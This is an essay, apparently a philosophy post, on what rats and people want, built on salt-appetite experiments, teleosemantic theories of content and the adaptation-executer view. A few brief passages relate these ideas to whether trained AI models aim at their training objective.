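Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether salt appetite depends on such experience by studying 12 rats that had never felt better after eating salt. Because rats seldom choose to drink very salty water, they fitted each rat with a thin tube to deliver liquid into its mouth. During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran into the rat's mouth. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing. The levers were only signals, and touching them did not deliver or prevent any of the liquids.

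The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salt solution.

The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, and all of them then stayed within 8 centimetres of it. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the drugs had not just made them more active. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a metal lever as attractive.

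Later that day the experimenters let the rats taste the strong salt solution again. Rats lick their paws and stick out their tongues when they like a taste, and gape when it disgusts them. They now made 40 times as many "liking" movements as on any earlier day, and less than half as many disgusted ones. But tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive than it had already become. That night, the rats drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 before the injection. After several days with free access to salt, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

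A rat that valued signals only by what had followed them should have kept away. The prediction-error formula that the reward theorists use would allow it to change its mind only gradually, as new outcomes arrived, and no new outcome had arrived. Robinson and Berridge instead use a model from Zhang and colleagues, in which the body's present state adjusts the learned value of a signal. Leaving out a term for later events, it is

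pull of the signal now = learned value + log κ

where κ represents the state of the brain's reward circuits. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the signal keeps its learned value. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If a shortage of sodium raises log κ to 5, the lever's pull becomes +3.

However, a general rise in κ would have made all three levers more attractive, and only the salt lever did become more attractive. The rats must have remembered something specific about it. They could not have remembered that it led to relief from a sodium shortage, because they had never been short of sodium in its presence. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered the sensation of saltiness, separate from any memory of how pleasant or unpleasant it was, which would mean that a taste connected the lever to the appetite.

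The result also matters for Pober's theory that to desire something is to predict that it will be rewarding. The rats had only ever found this solution disgusting. If they desired it when the lever appeared, then on this theory their reward systems must be able to predict reward from the state of the body, not just from past rewards.

Robinson and Berridge also looked for Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells, in the brains of 21 other rats. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos by 1,700% over normal in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Shortage alone raised it less and in fewer areas. This fits the idea that the lever and the bodily state work together. But the groups were small, with 21 rats divided among four conditions, and the rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, which the paper's summary lists among its findings, was not statistically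 significant (p = 0.11).

### Knowing where the salt is and knowing how to get it

On Stalnaker's definition, a rat that desires salt should do whatever would get it salt if its beliefs were true. Nibbling a lever that has never delivered anything is poor evidence of such a desire, because a signal can attract an animal that has no plan. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this kind of attraction. A better test would use a lever that does deliver salt.

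E. E. Krieckhaus and George Wolf ran such a test in 1968. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes how they trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups got solutions of different sodium salts, and the others got potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. They then depleted all six groups of sodium, gave them as much water as they wanted, and let them press the lever, which no longer delivered anything. Rats that had worked for a sodium salt pressed two to three times as much as the others. Other rats that had worked for table salt but were not depleted pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never received sodium.

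Spector concludes that the rats seemed to remember how they had obtained sodium, although they had not needed it at the time. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005) reports a similar memory for places. On alternate days, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in the one next to it. When both compartments were empty, rats that lacked sodium preferred the one where they had drunk salt, and the other rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. The preferences switched when the experimenters reversed which rats lacked sodium.

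But Anthony Dickinson and a colleague, Nicholas, found in 1983 that a rat can press a lever more when it needs salt without pressing *in order to get* salt. Steven Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain partly to learn how people might control it in future AI, gives a simplified account of their experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024). The rats' cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind the other. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door sometimes opened by itself. For the other half, the doors were swapped. The doors opened equally often overall.

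The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium and disconnected the lever. If the rats were using what they knew about the lever, those that had opened the salt-water door with it should have pressed more, but the two groups pressed equally. Both groups still pressed more when they needed salt, and more if they had often tasted it in that cage. The rats in Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment may therefore have remembered only that salt used to arrive in this place, not that the lever produced it.

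Dickinson and Bernard Balleine reported a similar failure with thirst. Their rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later made the rats thirsty instead and disconnected the lever and chain, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, did favour the lever. This is *incentive learning*, in which an animal has to experience an outcome in a new bodily state before it will work harder for that outcome in that state.

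Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that rats fail in the same way when they have to choose an action to get salt, unless they have tasted salt during the shortage. Their own rats approached the lever without needing such a taste first. Any account of salt appetite has to explain this difference.

### Byrnes's explanation

Byrnes suggests that two parts of the brain hold different information. One part, which includes the cortex, learns about the world and predicts what is coming. The other, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate rules, including something like "if the body is short of sodium and a taste of salt is about to arrive, encourage whatever the animal is thinking of doing". In the lever experiment, the learning part predicts salt whether or not the body is short of sodium. The innate circuits respond to that prediction by discouraging the animal during training and encouraging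 it after the injection.

For this to work, a specific prediction of salt has to reach the innate circuits. Byrnes thinks that predictions of particular bodily events, such as salt in the mouth or nausea, fade rapidly if there is a delay or distraction before the event. A more general prediction, of how good a plan is overall, extends much further ahead, but the brain has to learn it from experience. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. In Dickinson and Balleine's, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a food or water tray and push open a flap. By Byrnes's reasoning, the specific prediction would be too weak when the rats were at the lever, so they needed incentive learning to give the general prediction the right value.

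An observation Balleine made in 1992 supports this. Rats that had learned to press for food while very hungry kept pressing when they were full, but did not go to the tray. Other rats, which had learned while full, pressed slowly when hungry but visited the tray often. Tray visits changed immediately with the rats' hunger, while lever pressing still reflected how hungry they had been during training. The smell of food near the tray could have caused this, but Byrnes reports that a more careful experiment in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

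Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth.

In a January 2026 update, Byrnes admits he oversimplified this example. After Dickinson had gagged, even the distant idea of watermelon would probably have turned his stomach, so some bodily predictions, at least in humans, reach further ahead than the explanation suggests. Byrnes still thinks these predictions generally fade sooner than predictions of overall value.

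He had already revised his account in more basic ways. In 2020 he believed that pressing the lever released the salt water, until Berridge corrected him. He had also suggested that the thought of tasting salt was itself rewarding, and withdrew this after readers objected. A rat that found the thought rewarding would have no reason to do more than imagine the taste. In his present version, the innate circuits encourage whatever the rat is already thinking of doing, and since the lever has just appeared, the rat is probably thinking of the lever. That would also explain why both groups of Dickinson and Nicholas's rats pressed equally. On this account, being where salt used to arrive excited them, and the lever was an obvious thing to press.

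Byrnes mentions another possible explanation, that the rats had learned more than the experimenters supposed. Their ordinary food contained some salt, but they may sometimes have been slightly short of it. If so, they could have learned early in life that salty things are good when they are short of salt, and applied this to the 9% solution. Dickinson and Balleine met the same complication when they repeated their thirst experiment with weaker sugar water. Their rats no longer needed incentive learning, perhaps because the solution tasted so much like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

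Byrnes doesn't favour this alternative for salt, but *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite* reports an experiment that makes it harder to dismiss. Aldosterone injections normally made rats drink more salt solution. Rats that had always had salt solution in their cages didn't respond this way until they had spent some time without it. The paper suggests that young rats learn to associate raised aldosterone with taking salt. Aldosterone is only one of the hormones involved, so the whole appetite need not depend on learning. But researchers can't infer that a response is innate just because the animal has never had a severe shortage.

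On either account, what the rat pursues is salt in the mouth. Byrnes's innate rule mentions the body's sodium only as a condition for pursuing it. And if the rat learned the rule instead, it could have done so by finding salt pleasant at certain times, without learning anything about sodium in its blood. (Byrnes at first described evolution as having installed a goal in the rat, a description that Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed.)

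### Taste without sodium, and sodium without taste

Offer D gave the kidney patient a seasoning that tasted of salt but contained no sodium. Lithium chloride also contains no sodium, yet rats treat its taste almost exactly like that of table salt, according to Spector, who draws on Marvin Nachman's 1962 work. In a 1965 experiment by Handal, sodium-depleted rats licked vigorously within seconds of first tasting table salt or sodium bicarbonate, but hardly licked potassium chloride or calcium chloride. Rats therefore respond to a particular taste, which sodium and lithium share.

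In *Taste control over sodium intake in sodium deficient rats*, Morrison and Young used two solutions that normal rats seem to find very similar in taste, though one had five times as much sodium per millilitre as the other. Rats that lacked sodium drank equal amounts of both. If they had been keeping track of the sodium they took in, they should have drunk more of the weaker solution.

Researchers have also done the reverse and removed the taste. Sodium enters some taste cells through a channel, which researchers have blocked with the drug amiloride. They have also used mice that lack the channel in their taste cells. In both cases, sodium-depleted animals no longer show the usual increase in licking for a sodium solution, even though it would still restore their sodium. Spector explains that they presumably can no longer recognise it.

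In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared how salt in the mouth and salt in the stomach affect a group of cells in the brainstem of mice. These cells, next to a region called the locus coeruleus, become active when the animal is short of sodium. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, a review, reports that stimulating the cells with light made mice lick strong salt solution and even rock salt, and that silencing them cut the salt intake of sodium-depleted mice by 75%. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control* reports that salt in the mouth quickly quiets the cells, but salt that goes straight into the stomach does not.

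The pattern is easier to see in a table.

| What a sodium-depleted animal receives | Tastes of sodium? | Can restore sodium? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | yes | yes | licks it within seconds |
| Lithium chloride | almost the same | no | responds much as it does to table salt |
| Salt solution, with the taste channel blocked | no | yes | no extra licking |
| Salt straight into the stomach | no | yes | appetite cells stay active |
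| Potassium chloride | no | no | hardly licks it |

The animals' behaviour follows the taste column. An animal that wanted steady sodium for its own sake, and could tell when it was getting sodium, would instead accept both salt solutions without the taste and refuse the lithium. Cells that signal reward also follow taste. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings in which the taste of salt reduced the activity of dopamine cells in normal rats but raised it in depleted ones, by more than sugar had. These recordings extend Matthen's argument about hunger to salt, because the cells respond while the animal is still tasting it.

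But unlike the kidney patient, the rats didn't know what they were getting. A rat might want sodium and mistake lithium for it, as the patient mistook sugar for salt, or fail to notice that sodium is on its way from the stomach. It could also have misjudged the two solutions in Morrison and Young's experiment. So the table alone can't rule out that the rat wants the taste as a sign of sodium.

To want a taste as a sign of sodium, an animal needs something like a belief that the two go together. Robinson and Berridge's rats in the lever experiment had never experienced strong salt relieving a shortage, so it is hard to see where they would have got such a belief. An innate rule could make the taste attractive during a shortage, but that rule would not be a belief about what salt does. So when the rats lack sodium, they probably want its taste for its own sake.

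Even if the taste is a proxy, the body's sodium level still affects the desire. A shortage turns the appetite on. When the level rises again, other brain circuits limit further intake, according to *Sodium Homeostasis, a Balance Necessary for Life*. But a condition that makes something attractive need not be what the animal wants to change. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) includes salt among several examples of sensations that become pleasant in particular bodily states. Another is warmth, which feels better to someone who is cold. She can want that feeling without having any view about her core temperature.

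Jalowiec (1971) found that rats that lack sodium also tend to take more salt than they need. This counts against the view that they want the balance itself, but not decisively, since an animal with slow or inaccurate information about its sodium could overshoot while aiming at the right level. Jalowiec attributed the excess to aldosterone, which strengthens the other effects of the shortage. In rats without adrenal glands, he attributed it to their having repeatedly run short of sodium and recovered.

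Nobody has tested whether a rat wants its kidneys or its adrenal glands. An experimenter can remove the adrenal glands and offer the rat salt water, but can't offer it a choice between the salt water and getting the glands back. The rat's behaviour gives us no reason to think it has such a desire, because nothing it does depends on whether an organ or a drink is keeping it alive. The experiments also don't distinguish a desire for steady sodium from a desire for something that regulates it. Doing so would require an animal that could tell whether its sodium level was steady by luck or because something was correcting it.

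*Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons that regulate internal‐state‐dependent taste modification in mice* distinguishes the brainstem cells that Lee studied, which make sodium more appealing, from cells elsewhere in the brain that make strong salt less aversive. If rats have the same arrangement, two separate changes could have produced the liking and the reduced disgust in Robinson and Berridge's experiment. But researchers still don't know much of the wiring. *Molecular Ontology Predicts Output Connections From the Nucleus of the Solitary Tract* reports that some of the markers they use to identify cell types in the brainstem overlap too much to pick out a single type. *Modulation of attractive salt taste in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, notes that researchers don't yet know how the mammalian circuits that detect the hormones interact with the pathways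 for salt taste.

A more direct test would let the rats learn that the taste is misleading. Lithium would not work because it is poisonous, and a rat that stopped drinking it might only be avoiding illness. The experimenter would need a harmless substance that tasted of sodium but never relieved a shortage. The rats would be offered this alongside real sodium that tasted of something else, for long enough to learn that the substance didn't help. A rat that then switched to the real sodium would have been treating the taste as a sign of sodium, while one that kept choosing the taste as its sodium continued to fall would want the taste for its own sake.

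## Does a want aim at the purpose it evolved to serve?

A rat that lacks sodium licks whatever tastes of it. Where its ancestors lived, food with that taste contained sodium, which restored their sodium balance, kept them alive and so let them leave more descendants. The rat's tendency to lick such food is therefore consistent with a desire for the taste, the sodium, the balance, survival or descendants. Philosophers use the word *content* for what a mental state is about. The content of a desire is whatever would satisfy it, and any of these five things could be the content of the rat's desire.

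Imagined cases can separate the candidates by breaking the chain at one link at a time. Suppose the rat could understand these offers, and had to give up salty food to accept any of them:

1. A tasteless capsule contains all the sodium it needs.
2. A drug restores its sodium balance without its taking in any sodium.
3. A drug lets it live a full life with its sodium permanently out of balance.
4. A drug lets it raise twice as many young as it otherwise would, then kills it.

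A rat that wanted the taste for its own sake would refuse all four. A rat that wanted to take in sodium would accept only the first, one that wanted the balance would accept the first two, and one that wanted to survive would accept the first three. Only a rat that wanted descendants would accept all four.

Real rats can't understand the offers, and the rats that couldn't taste sodium could not recognise it when they got it. As far as anyone knows, no rat has beliefs about its future descendants. There may be no fact about which of the last three offers a rat would accept.

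### What the want was selected for

An animal's evolutionary history might show what it desires when its choices don't. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau founded an approach in the mid-1980s that explains mental content by biological function, according to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a trait's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. On this approach, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for.

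Papineau illustrates the approach in *Teleosemantics* with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, each prompting a particular response. On his view, the leopard call represents a leopard because its function is to make the monkeys behave in a way that suits the presence of one. If a monkey gives the call when there is no leopard, the call is false. The function of a desire is to bring something about rather than to fit what is already there.

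This kind of function, a *selected function*, depends on what earlier states of the same kind did, whereas the functionalist's functional role consists of what a state does now. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact duplicate of the kidney patient. (Philosophers call such a creature Swampman, after a story by Donald Davidson.) The duplicate would reach for the salt whenever the patient would, so by Stalnaker's definition she would want it. But she has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content depends on history, she wants nothing. Many people find that hard to believe, because she asks for the salt just as the patient does.

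A selected function also isn't enough to make something a desire. Kidneys evolved to regulate sodium, but nobody concludes that they want to regulate it. Papineau accepts this. His analysis relies on specific features of how beliefs and desires work together, and many simple biological systems lack those features. He also doubts that we should speak of representation outside language and everyday psychology.

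A well-known objection is that the theory gives every desire the same content. Selection favoured salt appetite because it led animals to eat salt, but eating salt mattered only because it restored their sodium, and restoring sodium mattered only because it helped them reproduce. The same reasoning applies to hunger, thirst and fear. If a desire is for whatever selection favoured it for, then every desire seems to be a desire for descendants.

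Papineau replied that only the effect specific to a given desire counts. Among organs, for example, the heart, lungs and kidneys all help keep an animal alive, but only the heart pumps blood, so pumping blood is the heart's own function. Similarly, hunger, thirst and salt appetite all help an animal leave descendants, but only salt appetite makes it seek salt.

The reply has to exclude effects that come too early in the chain as well as too late. Salt appetite makes a rat move its tongue, but nobody thinks the rat wants its tongue to move. We can exclude such movements because they vary with what the animal has learned. One rat walks to a corner, another presses a lever, and a third licks a spout, but in every case the appetite leads the rat to get salt.

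This rules out tongue movements, survival and descendants. It probably also rules out sodium balance, because the kidneys and adrenal glands contribute to it. The taste and the sodium both remain as candidates, since salt appetite makes the animal seek either of them. Evolutionary history supports sodium as the thing wanted, because the taste without sodium would not have helped the rat's ancestors. A rat that drinks lithium chloride would then want sodium and be mistaking the lithium chloride for it.

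The behavioural evidence suggested instead that the rat wanted the taste. A defender of selected functions can answer that behaviour alone will never reveal a mistake, because we can always redescribe the animal as wanting whatever it went for. That is an advantage of the theory, but it doesn't show that this rat is mistaken. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, objects that nothing about content follows directly from the fact that catching flies is an adaptation in frogs. Two biologists could agree on which frogs left more young, and why, while disagreeing about whether a frog wants flies or small dark things that move. We can learn from history which of the frog's catches did it any good without learning whether those were the ones it wanted.

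New desires cause another difficulty. None of the patient's ancestors wanted a device that regulates sodium, so natural selection can't have favoured that desire for its effects. Learning might also select desires for their effects, but she could want the device after reading a leaflet, before the desire has had any. A defender could say that she builds the new desire from older components, as a speaker makes a new sentence out of familiar words. But then her history explains only the components. To find out whether she wants the device or the steady sodium, we would still have to ask her, or offer her one without the other.

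### Hunger as part of a strategy

Matthen holds that hunger is a desire to eat that doesn't derive from any other desire. He distinguishes the *strategy*, an inherited pattern that determines when an animal gets hungry, from the *tactics* the animal chooses or learns, such as where to forage. The strategy's purpose is energy balance. Hunger moves the animal to act in ways that serve this purpose, but the animal need not want energy balance itself.

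Matthen's dog, for example, eats what is in its bowl without knowing that food will restore its energy or make it less hungry. Hunger is also not a desire to be rid of an unpleasant feeling. Matthen imagines a person with an eating disorder who knows that no amount of food will end her hunger. Her hunger still moves her to eat, as anyone else's does.

Matthen gives two reasons why a body produces a desire to eat, rather than just signalling that energy is low and relying on a general desire for health to make the animal eat. First, digestion takes time, so an animal that ate until its energy stores were full would keep eating for hours and eat too much. Second, low energy is only one of many occasions for eating. People also get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, in company, and when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their last meal was small. These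 occasions have nothing in common except that they are good times to eat under the strategy, so there is no single fact for the body to signal.

Some researchers have treated hunger at such times as a kind of error. In 1968 Stanley Schachter and colleagues studied airline crews on westbound flights across the Atlantic. On landing, the lighter crew members wanted to eat because they had gone many hours without food, while the heavier ones did not, because it was mid-afternoon local time. Schachter took findings like this to suggest that overweight people have trouble distinguishing real hunger from mere cues to eat. Matthen thinks he went too far. Where food is scarce, it helps to eat rich food whenever it is available, so eating in response to outside cues could have evolved because it worked.

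The variety of triggers is weaker evidence about what hunger is a desire for than it first appears. As with salt appetite, a desire need not be for the thing that triggers it, and some of the triggers fit Schroeder's view that hunger derives from a desire for balance. Someone who wrongly believes she had a small lunch might want to eat because she also wrongly believes her energy is low. Hunger triggered by the smell of baking is harder for Schroeder to explain. A person who knows she has just had a large dinner can still become hungry when dessert arrives. If her hunger depended on believing she needed energy, she should not be hungry once she no longer believed it.

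Patrick Butlin, whom Matthen cites, denies that hunger is a desire. He thinks hunger changes which things an animal finds rewarding, much as κ did in the model of the salt lever, so that food becomes attractive and the animal desires it. He and Matthen disagree about whether to call hunger a desire, but neither thinks that a hungry animal must want energy balance.

### Wanting as needing

In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, Hunter proposes a very different theory, that to want something is just to lack it and need it. This would make the body's needs part of what it wants. What a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A good knife is sharp, so a blunt knife wants sharpening, and a healthy geranium has water, so a dry one wants water. Hunter means this literally. He argues that wanting is the same in people as in plants and gears, and that it is neither a state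 of mind nor a tendency to act. People differ in that they can know what they want and act on that knowledge.

Hunter anticipates the obvious counterexamples. People want another scoop of ice cream without needing it, need exercise without wanting it, and often know what they want when they don't know what they need. He replies that needs can be slight as well as urgent. Everybody needs a little joy sometimes, and ice cream is one way to get it. On his view, a person who needs exercise does want it, but may also want to stay at her desk and finish a book. When she says "I don't want to exercise", she may only mean that she wishes she didn't need to. He adds that we can also be wrong about what we want, which is easy to forget because we pay most attention to the wants we know about.

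These replies keep the theory consistent, but they weaken the connection between wanting and choosing. On Hunter's view, a rat short of sodium would want sodium and would not want lithium chloride, which is poisonous. Yet the rat licks the lithium chloride and ignores sodium that it can't taste. To predict what the rat will do, we need a different notion, the one most philosophers mean by "desire". Hunter anticipates this response, and is somewhat attracted to the idea that "want" has more than one meaning and that he is describing only one of them.

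His theory doesn't settle what the kidney patient wants, either. He separates *constitutive* needs, which are part of being a good thing of a certain kind, from *instrumental* needs, which help to meet the constitutive ones. A knife has a constitutive need to be sharp and an instrumental need to be stored properly. If having kidneys is part of being a healthy human being, then a patient with a perfect device still lacks something she needs, so she wants kidneys, however content she feels. If steady sodium is part of being healthy but having kidneys is not, the device already gives her what she needs. To apply the theory, we must first decide whether health consists in having certain parts or in what the parts achieve.

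### Carrying out adaptations

Some biologists write as if animals aim to have descendants. In 1988 Robin Dunbar suggested that social systems within a species vary because its members apply one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides quote this in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) as an example of the view they oppose. They argue that an animal's traits reflect the conditions its ancestors faced, and that if its behaviour still helps it reproduce, this is because today's conditions happen to resemble those earlier ones.

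It is a mistake to conclude that an animal must represent, as its own goal, the outcome that natural selection favoured. Tooby and Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, blame this mistake on the human habit of seeing purposes everywhere. Even physicists will remark that a muon "wants to decay". The habit is especially misleading with behaviour because animals do have some mechanisms that pursue goals, by adjusting what the animal does until a state that the mechanisms represent comes about. Natural selection looks rather similar because it also involves feedback.

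The pair later illustrated the difference with the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They would rather ask what mechanisms make humans like salt, and how those mechanisms once suited people's need for salt and their chances of getting it, than ask how the salt is helping Susan have more children. They summed up their view by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", where *fitness* means, roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives.

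Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, popularized the idea. *Adaptation Executors*, by Yudkowsky and Grognor, uses taste as a test case. If human taste aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because taste evolved when calories were scarce. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky describes creatures that care only about fitness. They would eat because they believed food helped them reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. They would have no interest in sex with contraception.

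According to Yudkowsky, people aren't like that because brains could learn from reward long before they could reason about distant consequences. An early animal couldn't work out that fat eaten in autumn would help it to have young the following summer, but it could find fat delicious and learn where to get more. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

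Tooby and Cosmides thought that probably no computational system could have fitness as its goal. Yudkowsky thinks one could in principle, if it knew enough about what leads to reproduction, but that evolution had no easy way to produce one. Yudkowsky's weaker claim is more plausible. A person who read about genetics and resolved to have as many children as she could would be aiming at something close to fitness, and nothing seems to make that impossible.

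One reader objected that animals can both execute adaptations and maximise fitness, just as a chess computer only executes instructions but does so in order to win. On this view, animals maximise the fitness they can *expect*, and go wrong when their surroundings change. But a chess computer chooses moves by estimating how good each position is for winning, even in positions that nobody has seen before. Animals don't choose by estimating fitness in this way. For example, someone who learns that cheeseburgers are bad for her fitness doesn't find them any less tasty. If we count her as maximising expected fitness anyway, it is hard to think of anything she could do that wouldn't count.

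### Did evolution give the rat a goal?

In 2020 Byrnes wrote that the genes of the rats in the salt-lever experiment were "trying" to install a goal in the brain, to eat salt when short of it, and had succeeded before the rats ever needed it. Yudkowsky replied that this was technically false in a way that mattered a great deal. He argued that natural selection had applied one simple standard, fitness, but had produced rats with no concept of fitness and no coherent set of preferences. The rats had complicated machinery that, among other effects, made certain imagined states attractive. In his view, people mistakenly picture a simple goal of salt balance because they have similar machinery and it feels simple from the inside.

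Byrnes answered that he and Yudkowsky had different optimisers in mind. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was comparing evolution to the training of an AI system, with the whole brain as the product. Byrnes was thinking of a process inside one animal, in which innate circuits steer the part of the brain that learns. He expected future programmers to write a learning system of this second kind and then have to work out how to steer it, as the genes did. In that sense, he thought, one could say that genes "try" to give the learning part a goal, just as a gene "tries" to help build a white blood cell. He conceded that "try" was a metaphor, and that he should have written "the rat's neocortex subsystem" instead of "the rat's brain".

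This answers part of the criticism. Byrnes had described the goal as eating salt, not as fitness or salt balance, so rats' lack of a concept of fitness doesn't count against him. The complexity of the machinery doesn't count against a simple goal either. A desire for tea also depends on millions of brain cells that nobody can interpret, but a functionalist will still call it a desire for tea if it has the right causes and effects.

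Yudkowsky's warning is more persuasive as a prediction about unusual cases. An animal whose goal was "eat salt when short of it" should do whatever it has learned will get it salt. But Dickinson and Nicholas's rats apparently did not use what they had learned about their lever, and Robinson and Berridge's rats nibbled a lever that was only a signal for salt. Describing rats as having this goal works well for their ordinary behavior and less well in a laboratory, and we can't predict from the goal alone where the description will fail.

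### Shaped by prediction

In 2026 Alexander applied the distinction to language models in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Developers first train such a model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. Alexander argues that critics who therefore call the model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped it with what it does when it thinks. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people don't solve arithmetic problems by thinking about reproduction.

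He admits that the comparison is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the companies that design the models rather than to the models' training. He finds a closer match to training in predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". When she later does a sum, she carries the one without thinking about prediction.

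Alexander's main evidence about what goes on inside a model comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents the position in the line as a point on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares positions by rotating such curves. This is good evidence that the model does more than look up which token usually follows which. But the curves help Claude predict the line break, so they aren't evidence that it has some aim other than prediction.

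The salt-lever rats are better evidence for his view of wanting. They presumably predicted salt both before and after the injection, but wanted it only afterwards. So an animal's ability to predict something doesn't determine whether the animal wants it, however the animal acquired that ability.

That doesn't show what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. A system shaped for some result may not aim at that result, though it may come to, like the woman who resolves to have as many children as possible. Prediction also isn't the only thing that shapes models, because companies train them further after the first stage, for instance on people's ratings of their answers. To find out whether a model aims at prediction, we would need a case like the rat's four offers, where the model could choose between predicting accurately and bringing about some other result. Even then, it would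 be unclear whether the choice belonged to the network or to the character whose words it was producing.

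## Do the aims of the parts belong to the whole?

We can also ask whether any aims of the kidney patient's body parts belong to her. Her kidneys regulate her sodium, her heart keeps her blood moving and her immune system kills bacteria, mostly without her noticing. If these parts have aims, perhaps she has those aims too, simply because the parts are hers.

### Do organs have values?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that human bodies have values of their own. He compared the body to a thermostat, which feels nothing but has the goal, at least in an engineer's sense, of keeping a house within a set temperature range. If a thermostat has goals, Miller reasoned, then so does every homeostatic mechanism in the body, such as those that control temperature, blood sugar and muscle mass. An economist can infer a shopper's "revealed preferences" from what she buys, without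 asking her. Because body parts can't report preferences, Miller proposed inferring the body's preferences from what its parts do and what they evolved to do.

Miller was writing about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. He thinks alignment researchers pay too much attention to the brain, which makes up about 2% of a person's weight and is one of about 78 organs. He thinks this matters most when brain and body conflict. A teenager with anorexia says she shouldn't eat today, while her body shows signs that she may soon die if she doesn't. A depressed student wants to kill himself, but in Miller's view every organ except the student's brain wants him to live. Miller doesn't think the body should always win. If someone in severe pain from a terminal illness has signed a directive asking doctors to let her die, he thinks we might want an AI system to honour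 it, even though her body is still working to keep her alive.

Miller asked his Twitter followers whether bodies have values, and 1,553 replied, about 1% of the total. Of these, 35% said that bodies literally have unconscious values and preferences, 9% said that they do only metaphorically, and 40% said that they don't. Miller warned readers not to take the poll too seriously as data, because so few of his followers replied and he describes the typical follower as a centrist American man. The poll still suggests that many people find the idea plausible, but someone could think that her body has values without thinking that she shares them.

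Kidneys certainly have goals if a goal is only a state of affairs that something helps to bring about. Values and preferences seem to require more. If surgeons transplanted one of the student's kidneys into someone else, it would regulate that person's sodium much as it had regulated the student's. Nothing the kidney does depends on whose life it prolongs, so it is hard to see in what sense it wants *him* to live. Miller could reply that the value belongs to the whole body, whose organs together keep the student alive. But then he needs to explain how the body has an aim that its organs lack.

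We can also explain the conflicts without supposing that organs have values. The teenager may well feel hungry, in which case two of her own wants conflict. Her doctor can believe that she needs food and that starving is bad for her without believing that her heart prefers her to eat. Miller's practical advice holds despite this objection, since anyone who wants to help people should know what their bodies need.

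### From the kidney's aim to the patient's

We often credit a person with what one of her parts does. If the patient's stomach digests her lunch, she digests it, and if her hand touches the wall, she touches it. But many properties of parts don't carry over to the whole. Her cells are microscopic, for example, and she isn't. So we can't infer that she aims at steady sodium just because her kidneys do. Whether a property carries over depends on what the whole needs in order to have it. She needs only a part that digests lunch in order to digest it, but to want something, on a functionalist's view, she needs a state with the right connections to the rest of her mind.

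The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal explanations in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Suppose the patient snatches her hand off a hot stove. If asked why, she can say that it hurt. If then asked what it is about pain that makes her pull away, she has little to add. A further explanation would have to mention nerves and muscles, which don't feel pain or have reasons.

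The same distinction applies to her sodium. If she salted her soup because she wanted it saltier, the explanation is personal. But if a doctor says she is "retaining sodium", the explanation can only be subpersonal, and it would make no sense to ask her why she decided to retain it.

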